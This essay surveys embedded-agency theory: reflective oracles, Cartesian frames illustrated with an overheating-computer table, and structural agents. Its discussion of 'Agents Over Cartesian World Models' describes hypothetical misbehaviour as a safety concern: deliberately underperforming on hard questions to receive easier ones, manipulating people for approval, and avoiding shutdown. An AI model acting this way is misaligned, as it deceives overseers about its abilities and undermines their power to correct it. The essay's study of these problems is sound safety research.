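To choose, the agent removes the part of its model that predicts its own actions, substitutes each possible policy, and takes the one with the highest expected reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* states that this calculation ignores the self-prediction. Even an agent with a full forecast of its own behaviour therefore ignores that forecast when it chooses, which is close to the freedom that Joyce attributes to a human deliberator. The agent must also give every history a positive probability, because it could not condition on an action it was certain not to take.

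An agent's predictions, including those of its own actions, converge to the truth with probability 1 if its prior gives some weight to the universe it is really in. Such a prior is hard to construct because the true universe contains the agent, whose policy depends on the prior. Suppose two players each keep a list of policies that the other might follow. The first player's best policy is not on the second player's list, so a theorist adds it. This changes the second player's beliefs, and its best policy may change to one that is missing from the first player's list. Repeating these additions may never produce lists that contain both players' best policies.

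The solution is a set of universes that already contains the agents defined over it. The paper proves that reflective oracles provide one, even for agents that plan over an infinite future. It also constructs a new kind of oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions about the predictions of a mixture of machines that all consult it. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't reassign the probability of computations that never finish to arbitrary outputs. But all agents must share one prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action. The agents can therefore only approximate ideal planning, though the approximation improves over time. The paper proves that such an oracle exists but leaves open whether there is only one for a given prior.

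#### Choosing only the present action

Another of the paper's agents maximises only over its present action and uses the self-prediction for all later ones. This fits Levi's point that people can predict their future choices but not the one they are making now. But the paper proves that such an agent, if it plans a fixed number of steps ahead, can fail to converge to the best policy even when its prior gives weight to the true universe. The proof needs a specially chosen environment and a specially chosen computer language for measuring simplicity, so the failure may be rare.

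Of the approaches that start without a fixed decision node, this one comes closest to putting the whole decision-maker into the model, because the universe includes the program that maximises, but the designers still chose that program. The paper notes that changing the prior or the planning method changes the agent's policy, and therefore the universe the agent is trying to learn about. A weaker form of the regress argument still holds, because the model can correctly describe its own selection rule without that description selecting the rule.

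None of these ideal agents could run on a real computer. The paper suggests that a neural network trained on records of agents predicting one another is a practical counterpart, since it predicts without simulating an endless chain of guesses. The theorems do not cover such networks.

### Two boundaries in one world

The oracle constructions assume that someone has already separated the agent's actions from its percepts. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) studies that separation. A Cartesian frame is a decision table without probabilities. It consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of option and state.

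A computer that might overheat provides a small example, with invented numbers. It can follow a demanding plan or a cooler one, its fan can be on or off, and the room is either cool or hot. The demanding plan is worth 10 and the cooler one 8, and running the fan costs 1. With the fan off in a hot room, the demanding plan overheats the computer and earns nothing. If the agent controls both the plan and the fan, the frame has four rows and two columns, and each entry shows how much the resulting world is worth:

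```
                         cool room    hot room
    demanding, fan on        9            9
    demanding, fan off      10            0
    cooler, fan on           7            7
    cooler, fan off          8            8
```

If the agent is only the program that picks the plan, the fan belongs to the environment:

```
                 fan on,     fan on,     fan off,    fan off,
                 cool room   hot room    cool room   hot room
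    demanding       9           9           10          0
    cooler          7           7            8          8
```

Both tables contain the same eight worlds and differ only in where the boundary lies. Garrabrant and colleagues call the step from the first table to the second "externalizing" and the reverse "internalizing". They treat frames that differ only by duplicate rows or columns as equivalent, so the two columns with the fan on could merge into one.

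The boundary affects the advice. Suppose the room is hot with probability 0.3. In the first frame the best option is the demanding plan with the fan on, which is worth 9. In the second frame, the answer depends on how often the fan runs. If it runs one time in five, whatever the temperature, the plans are worth:

- demanding: 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.4
- cooler: 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.8

The program should then choose the cooler plan. Both recommendations are correct for the agents they describe.

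If an engineer wires the fan permanently on, the first table loses two rows. Garrabrant and colleagues call this "committing" and use it to represent an agent before and after it binds itself. They prove that committing and externalizing are enough to turn any agent into any of its *subagents*, a term that covers a member of a team and an agent that has given up some of its options.

Their theory lets a modeller move and study the boundary. But its most basic assumption is that an agent can choose freely among its options, and it leaves probabilities to future work. The theory also illustrates the regress simply. If the modeller moves the choice of plan into the environment as well, the table has a single row with eight columns. The frame then represents everything about the computer as part of the world, and its agent has only one option.

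### Choosing a whole way of deciding

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* keeps the boundary between agent and environment but models the agent's side in more detail. Its models contain environment states, observations, internal states and actions, connected by four functions. The agent *observes* the environment, *orients* itself by updating its internal state, *decides* on an action, and *executes* it. A "consequential" agent picks actions for their effects, while a "structural" agent treats its whole decide function as what it is choosing and assigns utility to the model with that function included.

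The essay expresses hope that some structural agents will be safer. A consequential agent that wants a person's approval has a reason to manipulate that person. A structural agent implements the decide function that the person would most approve of, and a function that openly manipulates people would get little approval. But the agent could still implement a function that only looks safe.

The decide function has the same role here as a policy node, and the same regress applies to it. The agent picks the function with the highest utility, but no part of the model represents that maximisation. The essay also leaves out what happens when other parts of the world depend on the function in ways that don't go through the actions it causes. It calls building models that include such dependence an open problem.

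That omission matters because of what the essay calls the input distribution problem. An agent that scores its decide function over the questions it expects to receive can improve its score by changing which questions it receives. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones. If people see its full ability, half of their questions are hard and it averages 0.75. If it deliberately answers hard questions badly, scoring 0.2, people may ask just one hard question in ten, and its average rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the essay's concern that an agent may hide its abilities so that people ask it easier questions.

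The essay ends with three further problems:

- *The boundary isn't real.* An agent may discover that it is made of the same stuff as its environment. People made this discovery about themselves and carried on acting, so an AI system might too. But if it came to regard the whole universe as itself, preferences about its decide function would turn into preferences about the world, and the safety benefit would be lost.
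- *The agent may have to be short-sighted.* An agent that adds up approval over a long future has a reason to avoid being shut down.
- *Nobody knows how to train for a type of agent.* Rewarding a system for using a decide function that people approve of looks the same, from the system's behaviour, as rewarding it for creating situations in which people approve of its actions.

The last problem weakens the reply that training fills the top node. Training does select a policy, but many selection rules inside the system could produce the same behaviour. The essay predicts that the training algorithm's biases will determine which rule develops, and it calls for tools that can inspect a system's internal reasoning.

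### Whether there is a fact about the boundary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nothing is an agent except relative to a "reference frame", by which they mean a set of prior commitments about what to count. They start from four conditions that a system must meet to have agency, and argue that each depends on such a commitment:

- *It has a boundary.* An analyst studying a learning algorithm that runs on a neural network could draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers. Earlier work shows that this choice can change what the optimal policy is.
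- *It is the source of its actions.* Here they rely on the point by Kenton and colleagues that the answer depends on which variables the model includes.
- *It has a goal.* Any behaviour is optimal for a reward that is always zero, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. An observer needs some further principle to rule out such goals.
- *It adapts.* A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, which one observer may count as adapting. Another may say that it never changes.

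Abel and colleagues describe this as a philosophical argument. They don't define reference frames mathematically or prove their main claim, though they expect others could do both.

If they are right, we can't say whether a diagram contains its decision-maker until we specify what counts as the decision-maker. That supports the reply that a model needs only the levels its question requires. But they also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes further than their examples justify. An engineer can test whether the program controls the fan by changing the program and watching the fan. If the fan doesn't respond, the first of the two tables lists options that the program doesn't have.

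Abel and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to choose a frame. One suggestion they discuss, building on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, is to prefer the frame that best predicts or explains the system. This is also a selection rule applied by an observer outside the frame.
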